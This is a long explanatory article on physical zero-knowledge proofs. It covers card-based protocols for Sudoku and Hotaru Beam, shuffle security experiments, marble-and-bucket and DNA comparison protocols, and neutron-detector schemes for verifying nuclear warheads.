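Only the protocol in the first row of the table has a soundness error. The UNO version uses card colors to check three Sudoku rows at once. Tanaka and colleagues attach three labels to the card on each cell, giving the cell's row, column and box. In their simpler version, the players scramble the order of all 81 piles, each made up of a card and its labels. They reveal the values and box labels, and check that each box label appears with all nine numbers. They then remove the box labels and repeat the check for columns and rows.

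The saving is smaller than the shuffle count suggests, because one of these shuffles involves 81 envelopes instead of nine. The players fill 243 envelopes in total in the three-shuffle version and 405 in the 90-card version. Still, Tanaka and colleagues consider their protocols simple enough for people to carry out on a full-size puzzle.

### A formal model, and players who break the rules

To prove that a protocol is secure, or that no protocol can work with fewer cards, researchers need an exact definition of what players may do. Most use the model that Mizuki and Shizuya published in 2014. It describes a protocol as an abstract machine that acts on a row of cards in three ways:

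- *Permute* rearranges the cards in a fixed way that everyone knows.
- *Turn* flips the cards in stated positions.
- *Shuffle* draws a rearrangement at random from a set Π, with a stated probability for each member, and applies it without anyone learning which one it was.

Only a turn can reveal anything, so a security proof has to show that the faces visible after each turn have the same distribution whatever the secrets are. In this notation, the random bisection cut of six cards has Π = {id, (1 4)(2 5)(3 6)}. The first member leaves the cards in place, and the second swaps cards 1 and 4, 2 and 5, and 3 and 6.

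A shuffle is *uniform* if every member of Π is equally likely, and *closed* if doing one member after another always gives a member of Π. The bisection cut is uniform, and it is closed because two swaps cancel out. The set {id, (1 2 3)}, which either leaves three cards alone or shifts them by one place, is not closed, because shifting twice gives an order that neither member produces. Ruangwises and Itoh explain that closed shuffles are practical because Alice can rearrange the cards while Bob looks away, and then Bob can do the same while Alice looks away. The combined rearrangement is still in Π, and neither player knows which member it is. If players use only closed shuffles, an AND protocol that always finishes and leaves its answer face down needs at least six two-color cards. Without this restriction, five are enough.

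The model assumes that a player who shuffles applies only rearrangements from Π, but Alice could do anything to the cards while Bob looks away. Koch and Walzer (2021) write in *Foundations for Actively Secure Card-Based Cryptography* that many protocols are secure only against "honest-but-curious" players, who follow the rules but try to learn from what they see. They proved that any protocol that is secure in the model and uses only uniform closed shuffles can also be made secure against players who deviate. Such shuffles are enough to evaluate any circuit. The paper also shows that players can replace every uniform closed shuffle with random cuts, which everyone can watch, if they add cards with a different back.

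Ono and Ruangwises rank shuffles by how easily players can supervise them. A full scramble is the easiest, because every resulting order is allowed and the players only have to see that someone is mixing the cards. A random cut comes next, because the players have to check that the cards stay in cyclic order. Pile shuffles usually also need envelopes or clips.

The ranking is also partly mathematical, because players cannot build a random cut of three cards from scrambles. If they scramble all three cards, all six orders become possible, including three that a cut never produces. If they scramble only two at a time, every order has a probability of the form m/2^r, where m and r are whole numbers, so no order can have the probability of 1/3 that a random cut requires.

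### What cards can prove in general

NP is the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check, and cards can prove knowledge of a solution to any of them. Alice encodes each bit of her solution as a face-down pair of cards. The players confirm that every pair contains one card of each color, using the row check with two columns. They then use the cards to evaluate a circuit that checks the solution, and reveal only its output. *Card-Based Computation in the Virtual Player Simulation Model* (Ruangwises, 2026) cites a protocol by Nishida and colleagues that computes any function of n bits with 2n + 6 cards, and one by Shinagawa and Nuida that needs only one shuffle.

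The general method takes many cards and many steps. With four bits per cell, a full Sudoku grid has 324 bits and takes 648 cards before the players begin to compute. The grid has 810 pairs of cells that must contain different numbers, and a circuit that compares each pair directly needs more than 3,000 ANDs. If the players evaluate it one gate at a time, each AND takes its own bisection cut. The method is efficient in theory, because the number of steps grows only moderately with the size of the puzzle, but hardly anyone would finish such a proof by hand. Researchers therefore design a separate protocol for each puzzle. By 2025 they had covered Nonogram, Nurikabe, Hitori, the 15-Puzzle, pancake sorting and many others.

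More recent protocols for Old Maid, UNO and President also use cards to simulate a missing player. The human players jointly carry out this player's moves, and none of them can see its hand.

### Counting the bends of a hidden line

Harder rules require more elaborate proofs, such as the one for Hotaru Beam that Otsuji and colleagues published in March 2026. The puzzle is a grid with circles called fireflies ("hotaru" in Japanese). The player draws a beam from a dot on each firefly along the grid lines until it reaches a firefly. Beams may not cross or branch, and together they must connect all the fireflies. If a firefly contains a number, its beam must bend that many times.

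Card proofs for other puzzles already covered connectedness. The new difficulty was letting Bob count the bends in a beam without seeing its shape. Otsuji and colleagues solve this by having Alice lay each beam in straight segments that alternate between horizontal and vertical. Bob then checks the number of bends by counting segments, so for a beam with three bends he counts four.

The board is a grid of face-down cards, most of which begin as "free". To add a segment after the first, the players do the following:

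1. Alice picks out the row or column that contains the current end of the beam. She marks it with a hidden card, and the players cut the piles so that Bob can't tell which one she took. Bob's own marker on the first pile later lets them restore the order.
2. The players cut the cards in that row or column cyclically and turn up the one that marks the end of the beam. Bob sees it, but not where on the board it belongs.
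3. Alice puts a second line of cards, the *mask*, underneath. It has a "used" card for each point the segment passes through, a "corner" card where the segment stops and "free" cards elsewhere. The players build it from cards that Bob has inspected, with cyclic shuffles that let Alice set the length secretly.
4. At each face-down position Alice shuffles the board card with the mask card below it, removes a "free" card, shows it to Bob and discards it. The remaining card goes back on the board.

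Step 4 also enforces the rule against crossing. If the new segment ran over a point another beam had already used, neither card at that position would be free, so Alice would have nothing to show. To hide whether the beam turns left or right, she prepares a mask for each direction and secretly chooses one.

The beam from an unnumbered firefly may bend any number of times, so Alice hides the count by adding zero-length segments until the total equals the number of points on the grid. To check that the fireflies are connected, the players keep a table of face-down true-or-false pairs that records which fireflies the beams have joined. At the end they always merge its columns n² times for n fireflies, because the number of merges needed could reveal something about the solution. Bob accepts if every entry then shows "true".

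The proof has no soundness error, but on a 10×10 grid with ten fireflies it takes 100 merges, plus 100 segments for every firefly without a number, and each of these requires several shuffles. It is useful as mathematics and as a source of methods for other puzzles, but it probably isn't practical as a game for two people.

### Can people follow a real shuffle?

All these proofs assume that nobody can follow the shuffle. Ueda and colleagues tested this with eleven students from their laboratory, who watched one of the researchers repeatedly cut a pile of eight cards and tried to track one card. Most gave up, but three could follow it with high probability by counting how many cards moved at each cut and adding up the numbers.

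The researchers then switched to a "Hindu cut", in which the dealer keeps the pile neatly aligned and moves cards from the bottom to the top, which makes them harder to count. The same three students could not follow it. For a larger test, the researchers turned two of the eight cards upside down, so that their backs looked different from the rest, and filmed a 30-second Hindu cut. They asked 72 visitors to a university open day which of the two upside-down cards was which. Sixty-four had no idea. The other eight said they were certain, but only three were right, and none of them was right about all five films in a follow-up test.

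This is good evidence that an ordinary observer cannot reliably follow a Hindu cut, but zero knowledge requires that nobody can do even slightly better than chance. If each of the eight confident visitors could identify the card 70 percent of the time, there would still be a 23 percent chance that none of them got all five films right. The 64 others did not have to guess, so the test could not detect weak impressions that they did not trust. It also did not include card sharps or people with slow-motion video. Ueda and colleagues call for a wider investigation.

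The bisection cut is harder to hide because it has only two outcomes, and an observer can count the swaps. *Secure Implementations of a Random Bisection Cut*, by Ueda, Miyahara and colleagues, recommends a "spinning throw". The players put the two packets on either side of a separator card, hold them together with a rubber band and toss the bundle like a coin. The researchers filmed a throw in 4K at 60 frames per second and could not tell the result even in slow motion. They suggest putting the bundle inside a foam ball to guard against faster cameras.

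A shuffle that nobody can follow may still favor some outcomes. If the bundle landed the way it started 51 percent of the time, as coins do, the black card in the six-card AND would let an observer guess Alice's bit with 51 percent confidence instead of 50. A second throw would reduce this to 50.02 percent.

*Confidentiality in a Card-Based Protocol Under Repeated Biased Shuffles* (Kim and Cetinkaya, 2025) analyzes a more damaging habit, which is that people asked to cut a deck tend to move at least one card. A uniform cut of five cards would leave them in place one time in five. Suppose Bob's bit in the five-card trick is 0, so the cards start as RBBRB if Alice's bit is 1 and as BRBRB if it is 0. If Alice always moves at least one card and Bob sees BRBRB at the end, he knows the cards did not start in that order, so her bit must be 1. If her bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, he can learn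 it this way in a quarter of all games.

Repeating the cut quickly repairs the leak. According to their formula, when the cards end in one of the two orders that give Alice away, Bob's best guess is right this often:

| Cuts, none of which leaves the cards in place | Bob's best guess is right |
|---|---|
| 1 | 100% |
| 2 | 57% |
| 3 | 52% |
| 4 | 50.5% |

Kim and Cetinkaya do not measure how strong the habit is in real players, but the table covers the worst case, in which Alice never leaves the cards alone. Quanta Magazine's *Seven Perfect Shuffles Randomize a Deck of Cards* (2026) describes how mathematicians are also bringing the theory of the ordinary riffle shuffle closer to practice by letting the cuts differ from one shuffle to the next.

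In the Sudoku proof with one card per cell, a bad shuffle of the envelopes could reveal information about Alice's solution, but Bob would still see any repeated number. Alice therefore has good reason to keep shuffling until she is satisfied. Because the cards stay on the table between checks, Bob has to make sure Alice doesn't secretly swap them. Otherwise, she could pass the row checks with one grid and the column checks with another.

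Marked or worn cards can also reveal the secret. If Bob notices a crease on the back of a card in the second row, he can learn what the cell contains when the players open that row. The open-day test shows that people can lose track of two odd-looking cards that look alike, but a card with a unique crease remains recognizable after any shuffle.

Visible differences are harmless if they reveal only what the protocol allows. Ueda and colleagues use them to replace the bisection cut with an ordinary random cut. They turn the first card of each half upside down, cut the whole pile, and then move cards from the top to the bottom until an upside-down card is on top. Either half may now be first, and nobody can tell which because the two marks look the same.

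The faces also matter once players reuse the cards. Suppose one of the nine 5s has a small stain on its face. If Bob sees it during the check of row 2 and again during the check of column 7, he knows that the cell where they meet contains a 5. In the 2007 protocol the players open each card only once, so Bob would learn nothing about the column from the stain. Removing the soundness error therefore added the physical assumption that copies of the same number look alike on both sides. A deck in which every card is different avoids this. In *Card-Based Cryptography Meets Formal Verification*, Koch, Schrempp and Kirsten give the weaker assumption about indistinguishable cards as one reason to study such decks. In Ruangwises's two-deck proof, only the cards within each set of nine need matching backs, and the two decks may differ in size.

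## Mathematical proofs about physical objects

In the card proofs, Bob can see the puzzle. When the claim is about an object he is not allowed to examine, the protocol has to use the object itself. Glaser and colleagues illustrated this in 2012 with an example in which Alice wants to convince Bob that two small bags hold the same number of marbles without revealing the number.

1. Alice prepares ten pairs of buckets. For each pair, she picks a large random number and pours that many marbles into both buckets.
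2. Bob chooses nine of the pairs and checks that the two buckets in each pair match.
3. Alice pours one bag into each bucket of the remaining pair.
4. Bob counts the marbles in these two buckets and accepts if the totals are equal.

In the first section's marble example, Alice had to know how many marbles her cups held because her buckets complemented them. Here she never has to count the marbles in the bags. If the bags hold different numbers, she can pass only if she prepares a pair of buckets with the opposite difference and Bob leaves that pair unopened, which happens one time in ten.

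### The leak in the marble proof

Glaser and colleagues write that Bob learns "arbitrarily little" about the number of marbles, and Fisch and colleagues worked out how much. Suppose each bag can hold up to n marbles, and Alice draws her random number from 0 to N − 1. If each bag holds x marbles, Bob's final count is equally likely to be any number from x to x + N − 1. This range shifts with x, so a count near either end can rule out some values of x.

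For example, let n be 50, N be 100 and x be 30. Bob's count then lies between 30 and 129. If he counts 35, he knows that a bag holds at most 35 marbles. If he counts 125, he knows that a bag holds at least 26, because Alice added at most 99. He learns nothing from a count between 50 and 99, because each of these is equally likely whatever the bags hold. Bob therefore learns something with probability 1/2, or n/N in general.

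Alice can reduce the leak by using more marbles. With N = 5,000, the leak is 1 percent. But Bob learns more if they repeat the proof on bags with the same contents, because the lowest count he has seen gets closer to x. After about N repetitions, he knows x almost exactly.

The detectors that Glaser and colleagues wanted to illustrate with the marbles would not leak in this way, because they count like a clock with eight hours. A detector that starts at 5 and records 4 more neutrons shows 1. If the starting count is uniformly random, the final count is too, however many neutrons the detector records. Ordinary buckets don't return to zero when they are full, so Fisch and colleagues had to get the same effect another way.

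### The repaired protocol

Their solution gives Alice two pairs of buckets to choose from. She now has to know x, which must be less than N.

1. Alice prepares k sets of four buckets. For each set she draws a hidden start r from 0 to N − 1. She puts r marbles into each bucket of the "low" pair and r + N into each bucket of the "high" pair, and seals all four.
2. Bob picks one set at random to stay sealed. He opens all the others and checks them.
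3. If r + x is at least N, Alice keeps the low pair of the sealed set. Otherwise she keeps the high pair. She destroys the pair she doesn't keep.
4. Bob decides at random which of the two remaining buckets is for which bag.
5. Alice pours in the bags. Bob counts and accepts if the totals are equal.

With N = 100 and 30 marbles in each bag, the protocol gives these results:

| Hidden start | Low pair | High pair | Alice keeps | Final count |
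|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100 | high | 130 |
| 40 | 40 | 140 | high | 170 |
| 69 | 69 | 169 | high | 199 |
| 70 | 70 | 170 | low | 100 |
| 85 | 85 | 185 | low | 115 |
| 99 | 99 | 199 | low | 129 |

Starts from 70 to 99 lead to final counts from 100 to 129, and starts from 0 to 69 lead to final counts from 130 to 199. Each number from 100 to 199 is therefore the final count for exactly one of the 100 possible starts. Alice draws each start with probability 1/100, so Bob sees each count with probability 1/100.

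The argument works for any x below N. The starts from N − x to N − 1 give the counts from N to N + x − 1, and the remaining starts give the counts from N + x to 2N − 1. Bob's count is therefore uniform on the numbers from N to 2N − 1, regardless of what the bags hold. A simulator can run the protocol with empty bags and produce exactly the same distribution, so the protocol is perfectly zero-knowledge.

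Bob must not find out which pair Alice kept. If he counted 115 and knew he had the low pair, which started with at most 99 marbles in each bucket, he could conclude that each bag held at least 16.

Suppose that Alice is lying and the bags hold 30 and 32 marbles. To pass, she needs a set whose two buckets differ by two marbles, with the fuller bucket matched to the bag of 30. If she rigs more than one set, Bob opens at least one of them and catches her. If she rigs exactly one, Bob leaves it sealed with probability 1/k, and he then matches the buckets to the bags the way she needs with probability 1/2. The soundness error is therefore at most 1/(2k).

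This error shrinks slowly as sets are added. Ten sets give an error of 1 in 20, and reaching one in a million would take 500,000 sets, or two million buckets. Repeating the whole proof would need far fewer, since five rounds with ten sets each already give 1 in 3.2 million. Glaser and colleagues say the players can in principle repeat their protocol as often as Bob wishes, but Fisch and colleagues object that it uses up its input, because the marbles from the bags end up mixed with those in the buckets. Alice could refill the bags, but Bob would not know whether she had refilled them correctly. A warhead does not have this problem, because it is still there after a measurement.

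### A trusted referee and a public record of cheating

Fisch and colleagues also wanted a general way to prove such protocols secure. They used *universal composability*, cryptographer Ran Canetti's framework for comparing a protocol with an ideal world. In that world, Alice gives her bags to a referee both players trust. The referee counts the marbles and tells Bob only whether the numbers are equal.

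The real protocol is secure if a cheat can achieve nothing in it that he couldn't achieve in the ideal world. The framework defines this precisely using a hypothetical outside observer who decides what is in the bags, sees both players' verdicts and talks to the cheat throughout. If no such observer can tell the real world from the ideal one, the protocol is as good as the referee. For the original marble proof, an observer's advantage in telling them apart is at most n/N.

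The observer is watching live, so the simulator cannot discard failed attempts the way the jealous rival did with his film of the cave. But because it is running a make-believe version of the protocol, it can look inside every sealed container without anyone noticing.

To apply this to objects, Fisch and colleagues divide a protocol into two layers. In the *physical layer*, people pour marbles, seal buckets and carry them around. The *logical layer* replaces each action with a command to an incorruptible record keeper, who notes what each bucket contains, who holds it and whether it is sealed. A player can ask to see a bucket's contents only if he holds the bucket and it is unsealed.

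The one exception is a command called *Force*, which any player can use on any bucket at any time. The record keeper tells that player what is inside and tells everyone else that the player has used the command. This represents a player smashing a sealed bucket in front of the others.

The security proof covers only the logical layer. A composition theorem extends it to real buckets, provided that every physical action does exactly what the corresponding command does. The list of commands must also be complete. For example, it has no command for lifting a sealed bucket, yet Bob could tell 40 marbles from 140 by feeling the bucket's weight. Fisch and colleagues acknowledge that completeness is a physical assumption, meaning that any action missing from the list must be either irrelevant or recognizable as cheating.

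The Force command is also why the model covers only cheats who want to avoid being caught. The proof cannot stop Bob from breaking a bucket; it guarantees only that Alice will know. An inspector's government might decide that a warhead design is worth a diplomatic scandal, so inspections also need guards and locked doors.

States may also have more complicated aims than the model allows. Marleau, Brubaker and colleagues (2015), in *Report on a Zero-Knowledge Protocol Tabletop Exercise*, describe a review of the marble approach by specialists at two US weapons laboratories, Sandia and Los Alamos. They point out that a host might fail a test on purpose, as a threat or to keep others guessing about its arsenal. They also expect both sides to want to convince third countries of a result, but a zero-knowledge proof does not do this.

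### Why the prover needs no secret

In a digital proof, the ideal referee has too little computing power to solve a hard puzzle alone, so the prover has to give it a solution, called a *witness*. A referee for physical claims can measure the object, so the prover only has to provide access. Unlike the card proofs for Sudoku, such a proof therefore does not show that the prover knows anything. Alice does need to count her marbles in the repaired protocol, but she can do that on the spot.

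This makes physical proofs easier in one respect. Proving a digital protocol secure in Canetti's framework requires a simulator that can extract the witness from a prover without rewinding it. But then a dishonest verifier could extract the witness too, and the protocol would not be zero-knowledge. Digital protocols avoid this problem only with a prior arrangement that both sides trust, such as a published random string. Physical protocols have no witness to extract, so they don't fundamentally need such an arrangement, although they still need their physical assumptions.

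### Proving that two DNA profiles differ

Fisch and colleagues' main example outside arms control starts from a taste test. Alice claims she can tell Coke from Pepsi, and Bob gives her unmarked cups to identify. If he secretly gives her Sprite, her answer tells him something about her sense of taste that she never agreed to reveal. To prevent this, she watches him fill the cups and covers each with a lid that has her secret signature on the inside. After tasting, she writes down her answer, then checks the signature under the lid before showing Bob what she wrote.

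The DNA protocol lets a suspect show the police that his profile differs from one found at a crime scene. A profile lists the lengths of short repeated sequences at fixed places in the genome. US laboratories used 13 places at the time, and a person has two lengths at each, one from each parent. Innocent people may refuse to give a sample because they don't want the police to have this information. In the protocol, a forensic team from the public defender's office acts as the prover:

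1. Both sides together prepare one test tube with DNA from the crime scene and one with DNA from the suspect. The defense closes each tube with a tamper-evident seal that has a random pattern, and notes which pattern is on which tube. The police cover the patterns.
2. The police choose a tube out of sight and hand it over.
3. The defense checks that the seal is intact, opens the tube without uncovering the pattern, analyzes the DNA and commits to an answer.
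4. The police uncover the pattern. If it is one of the original two, the defense reveals its answer.
5. The police check whether the answer is right.

The defense always answers correctly if the profiles differ. If they are the same, the defense can only guess, so it passes each round with probability 1/2. The police learn nothing else, because they already know which tube they handed over. They could learn something from the answer if they substituted a sample from someone else, perhaps the suspect's brother, but they would have to guess a random pattern to forge the seal.

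The protocol keeps the suspect's profile from the police, but the defense team sees both profiles. It also assumes that two samples from the same person are always indistinguishable. But a crime-scene sample may be degraded or dirty, while the suspect's is fresh. A dishonest team could then recognize the tubes by their condition and pass every round even though the profiles match. Both sides would have to remove all such differences when they prepare the tubes.

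Fisch and colleagues extend the idea to a search of a whole village. With 400 residents, the defense receives 401 covered tubes in random order and has to pick the one from the crime scene. If a resident has the same profile, the defense picks the wrong tube at least half the time.

A test of parentage uses the marble method instead. Parent and child must share at least one length at each place. The laboratory can disguise a length by cutting out the DNA fragment with a random amount of extra material on both sides, which works like adding a random number of marbles. But both of a person's fragments get the same extra amount, so if their lengths are 120 and 132, the lengths are hidden but the difference of 12 is still visible. Fisch and colleagues therefore suggest showing only one of the two fragments, or comparing fathers and sons on the Y chromosome, which has no second copy.

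They also describe a DNA proof that needs no seals, because the police watch everything through a glass screen. It applies when the suspect has a length that does not occur in the crime-scene sample. Choosing one length at each of the 13 places gives a set of possible combinations, and adding the suspect's DNA to the sample makes this set at least 1.5 times as large. With 15 copies of the samples, the factor grows to more than 400. The defense commits to rules that turn combinations into numbers, the police name a random number, and the defense must show a combination that produces it. The defense can always do this if the set is the larger one, but at most half the time if it is not.

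If the police watch through glass, they no longer need an assumption about seals, but they must assume that the defense cannot alter the measuring device while they are looking. Fisch and colleagues do not know whether every physical zero-knowledge proof has a version that works through glass.

### Circuits that the parties destroy

Each of these protocols proves one kind of claim, and the 2014 paper had no physical equivalent of the general method for digital claims. Fisch, Freund and Naor (2015) found one in *Secure Physical Computation using Disposable Circuits*. They prove that two parties can compute any function of their physical inputs, such as whether two objects have the same mass, shape and composition, while leaking at most one extra bit to either party. The result also holds for more than two parties and against opponents with unlimited computing power.

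It requires *disposable circuits*, cheap pieces of hardware that the parties can completely destroy after the computation. They are a variant of the tamper-proof token, a device such as a smart card that one party programs and gives to the other. *The Landscape of Security from Physical Assumptions* (Koch, 2021) lists two assumptions behind such tokens. The holder cannot extract the token's program or secrets by any engineering method, and the token cannot send anything back to its maker except through the protocol. A dishonest maker could still program the token to record whatever it processes, so destroying it matters after it has handled data about a secret object.

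The extra bit comes from what cryptographers call *input-dependent abort*. A dishonest party can make the computation fail only if the other party's secret has some chosen property. For example, an inspector could build a circuit that fails if an object contains more than 4 kg of plutonium, and would learn whether it does from whether the run fails. Each run leaks only one bit, but twenty runs with different questions could single out one value among a million. The host would see some of the runs fail, and would have to decide how many failures to attribute to unreliable equipment before suspecting the inspector of cheating.

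This general method also brings back the electronics that Glaser and colleagues wanted to avoid. The host does not have to prove that a chip contains no Trojan, as long as it can isolate the chip during the test and destroy it afterward. The inspector still has to trust the measurement that feeds the circuit. An attacker may also try to reset a token to an earlier state and reuse it. *Cryptography with Disposable Backdoors* (Chung, Georgiou and colleagues, 2020) shows how single-use quantum keys could prevent this, and names physical computation as an application. The method requires storing quantum states, which makes it a distant prospect for an inspection site.

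### From buckets to neutron detectors

To compare two warheads, Fisch and colleagues replace the buckets with neutron detectors and the marbles with neutrons. The host prepares k sets of four detectors with hidden starting counts. For each set, the inspector tosses a coin. If it lands heads, he reads the detectors and checks the starting counts. If it lands tails, he names a random angle, and the host fires neutrons at both objects and collects those that scatter at that angle. The host then hands over the pair whose count lies between N and 2N − 1, and the inspector checks that both detectors show the same number.

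The secrecy proof carries over from the buckets, but it takes several things about detectors for granted:

| With buckets | With detectors | What the proof assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Alice pours in r marbles | The host exposes a detector to a neutron source for a secret time | The exposure adds exactly r counts, and the inspector cannot work out how long it lasted |
| A seal hides the marbles | The detector keeps its count until someone reads it | Nobody reads it early, and no stray neutrons change it |
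| Alice pours in a bag | The host fires neutrons at an object | Both objects receive the same dose from the same position |
| Bob counts | The inspector reads the detector | The reading is accurate, and the host has not altered the count |

The first assumption is false for real neutrons, because they arrive at random. A source that delivers 1,000 neutrons on average may deliver 970 or 1,030. Two detectors that each record about 1,000 neutrons from identical objects show exactly the same number less than 1 percent of the time, so a host with two genuine warheads would nearly always fail. The protocol has perfect completeness only if neutrons can be delivered in exact numbers.

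The inspector therefore has to accept small differences, so Fisch and colleagues add a tolerance δ. They acknowledge that this reveals the difference between the two counts, which is harmless if the difference is only noise but tells the inspector about any real variation between two warheads of the same type. N must also be larger than the greatest possible difference plus δ. Otherwise, the host could pass off a difference of almost N as a small one, since the low and high detectors start exactly N apart.

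The assumption about reading depends on what the host knows. If the host knows in advance how many neutrons its warhead scatters at every angle, it can pick the right pair of detectors without reading them. Otherwise it has to read all four after the exposure, which gives it a chance to tamper with them.

A counter that resets to zero at N removes this choice, like the eight-hour clock. The host supplies the counter, and the inspector tests it with detectors to which he has added random numbers of neutrons, so that the counter cannot detect whether it is being tested. If a hoax looks different at every angle, 62 pairs of detectors reduce the soundness error to one in a million. The first method needs 20 sets of four to do the same. But this method again relies on an assumption about electronics, that the host cannot control the counter remotely once the inspector has it.

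Honest mistakes can also reveal secrets. In *Zero Knowledge Protocol*, Marleau, Brubaker and colleagues examine detectors whose hidden counts complement the expected measurement, like the buckets in the first section. If the neutron source fails to switch on, the inspector sees the hidden counts and can calculate the whole secret image from them. If an object is slightly out of position, its edges appear as lines with too many counts on one side and too few on the other. A misalignment too small to notice in one measurement may become visible over many measurements.

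If the source fails, random starting counts are safer than complementary ones. In the example with 30 marbles, a complementary start is always 70, which reveals the secret. In the repaired protocol, Bob would see a random number from 70 to 169 instead of one from 100 to 199, so he would learn about as much as from the original marble proof. To guard against misplaced objects and faulty sources, Philippe and colleagues suggest that the host could commit to the result before opening it. An inspector would presumably have to treat a host's refusal to open a result as a failed test.

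The soundness error depends on another physical fact. Let β be the chance that a hoax scatters the same number of neutrons as the real object at a randomly chosen angle. Fisch and colleagues prove that the error of their first detector protocol is at most ((1 + β)/2)^k. To bring this bound down to one in a million, the inspector needs:

| β | Sets of four detectors |
|---|---|
| 0 | 20 |
| 0.5 | 49 |
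| 0.9 | 270 |
| 0.99 | 2,757 |

About half of the sets go into measurements, so detecting a hoax with β = 0.9 would require about 135 measurements. Marleau and colleagues estimate that a single measurement could take from tens of minutes to hours, and they consider it unrealistic to make many more than tens of measurements per object. Recording many angles at once would help, because the hoax would then have to match at all of them. How closely a hoax can match depends on how neutrons travel through plutonium, uranium and whatever the host substitutes for them.

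## Computer simulations of neutron inspections

Glaser, Barak and Goldston used a program called MCNP to find out how well neutron inspections can distinguish a hoax from a genuine item. MCNP simulates neutrons one at a time. It randomly picks how far each neutron travels and what happens when it hits a nucleus, using known probabilities for each material, and then counts the neutrons that reach each detector. Physicists call this the Monte Carlo method.

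### What a neutron beam shows

The beam comes from a generator that fuses two heavy forms of hydrogen and emits neutrons of about 14 MeV (million electronvolts). These neutrons penetrate metal well. An inch of steel removes 44 percent of them from the beam, and an inch of aluminum removes 27 percent (Philippe, Goldston and colleagues, 2016, *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification*).

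Detectors behind an object therefore record a shadow image, or radiograph, with fewer counts where the object is thicker or more opaque to neutrons. Detectors at the side record neutrons that the object scatters and neutrons from any fissions the beam causes. These counts depend more on what the object is made of.

The simulation that Glaser and colleagues published in 2012 modeled a simplified pit, the plutonium core of a warhead, inside a steel drum lined with fiberboard. The drum stood inside a curved bank of 5,400 detector positions, each about an inch square. Anyone who saw the resulting image could estimate the size of the pit and the thickness of its shell, so no host would show it to an inspector.

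### Detectors that count like a clock

The 2012 proposal lets the inspector see only the difference between two such images. Suppose a detector records 137,531 neutrons. The typical random error is the square root of this number, about 371, so differences of a few hundred neutrons are noise. The leading digits would reveal the design. Glaser and colleagues keep only the part in between. Their detector works like the eight-hour clock of the previous section, moving forward one step for every 512 neutrons. In this example it takes 268 steps, which is 33 times around the clock plus 4 steps.

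Before the inspection, two matching detectors start at the same random value, say 5. One goes behind the reference item and the other behind the inspected item. If both items are genuine, each detector moves forward by 4 and shows 1, which mathematicians write as 5 + 4 = 1 (mod 8). If a hoax lets more neutrons through, so that its detector moves forward by 6 instead, the readings are:

| Shared start | Reference item (+4) | Genuine item (+4) | Hoax (+6) |
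|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| 2 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 7 | 3 | 3 | 5 |

The start is random, so a single reading reveals nothing, but the hoax's reading is always two steps ahead of the reference's. The inspector counts the shorter way around the clock, so 6 and 0 are two steps apart.

Genuine pairs will often differ by one step, because the noise in the difference between two counts is about 525 neutrons, slightly more than a step. The clock can also hide a large difference. If a hoax changed a count by 4,096 neutrons, or about 3 percent, the clock would move a full turn and show the same value as before. To pass, however, the hoax would have to produce such a coincidence at nearly every detector it affects.

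Glaser and colleagues simulated an array of 22 × 22 detectors. Removing 800 grams of plutonium from the pit left a clear pattern in the differences, as did replacing the plutonium metal with lead or with plutonium dioxide containing the same mass of plutonium. They presented these results as images, without error rates.

### Filling every detector to the same total

The 2012 detector was hypothetical, and an electronic version would bring back the danger of hardware Trojans. In 2013 Glaser, Barak and Goldston, in *Toward a Secure Inspection System for Nuclear Warhead Verification Without Information Barrier*, proposed bubble detectors instead. These are vials of gel that contain tiny droplets of superheated liquid. A neutron can make a droplet boil into a visible bubble, which stays in the gel. The vials contain no electronics, but they also don't return to zero after eight bubbles, so the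 host has to hide the count with a preload. Glaser, Barak and Goldston (2014), in *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification*, presented the approach in the journal *Nature*. An inspection would go as follows:

1. The two sides agree on a total, N_max. This is usually the average number of bubbles that a detector would collect with nothing in the beam.
2. The inspector names the detector positions and the direction from which the beam will hit the container.
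3. The host works out how many bubbles each detector should collect behind a genuine item, N_exp. It can do this by measuring its own warheads in private.
4. For each position, the host takes two detectors and exposes them to neutrons until they contain N_max − N_exp bubbles on average. It covers them so that the inspector can't see the bubbles.
5. The inspector decides which of the two goes behind the reference item and which goes behind the inspected item.
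6. After the exposure, the inspector uncovers the detectors and counts the bubbles.

Suppose N_max is 1,000. If the host expects 300 bubbles in a detector behind a thick part of the warhead, it preloads that detector with 700. If it expects 900 in a detector near the edge, it preloads 100. With a genuine item, both detectors end up with about 1,000 bubbles, so the image is flat.

### Why the noise carries no information

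When random events, such as neutrons reaching a detector, occur independently and at a constant rate, their number follows a *Poisson distribution*. If the mean is a, the probability of exactly k events is e^(−a) a^k / k!, and the typical deviation from the mean is √a.

Let a be the mean of the preload and b the mean of the count during the inspection. A total of n bubbles can consist of any number k of preloaded bubbles and n − k new ones, so its probability is a sum over k from 0 to n:

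```
P(n) = Σ  e^(−a) a^k / k!  ×  e^(−b) b^(n−k) / (n−k)!

     = e^(−(a+b)) / n!  ×  Σ  n! / (k! (n−k)!)  a^k b^(n−k)

     = e^(−(a+b)) (a+b)^n / n!
```

The last step uses the binomial theorem. The result is another Poisson distribution, which depends only on a + b. The host chose the preload so that this sum equals N_max at every position, so neither the average nor the noise depends on what is in the container. As Philippe and colleagues point out, the inspector could have drawn the same random numbers before the inspection. A simulator for this protocol therefore needs only N_max as input.

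This works only if the preload is random as well. Suppose the host instead counted the preloaded bubbles and stopped at exactly the right number:

| Position | Preload | Expected new bubbles | Typical noise, random preload | Typical noise, exact preload |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside the object | 0 | 1,000 | 32 | 32 |
| Near the edge | 100 | 900 | 32 | 30 |
| Thick part | 700 | 300 | 32 | 17 |

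Every detector would still average 1,000. But after several measurements, an inspector could recognize the thick part because its counts varied less.

### The inspector's choice

The host could preload some detectors with the complement of a hoax, just as Alice could prepare a different bucket for each cup. The inspector's choice in step 5 guards against this.

In the 2013 version, the inspector chooses separately for each pair of detectors, so on average half the positions get the wrong preload in a single pass. *A Zero-Knowledge Protocol for Nuclear Warhead Verification* (Glaser and Goldston, 2015) has the inspector assign whole arrays, which is simpler but gives the host an even chance in each round.

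Philippe and colleagues calculate the host's chances for a batch of n items that includes the reference. The host's best plan turns out to be replacing either one item or all of them except the reference. In the second case, it supplies n − 1 preloads for the hoax and one for the reference. The inspector gives the reference its own preload with probability 1/n. Otherwise there is a mismatch, which goes unnoticed with probability at most β. The host therefore succeeds with probability at most:

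1/n + (1 − 1/n)β

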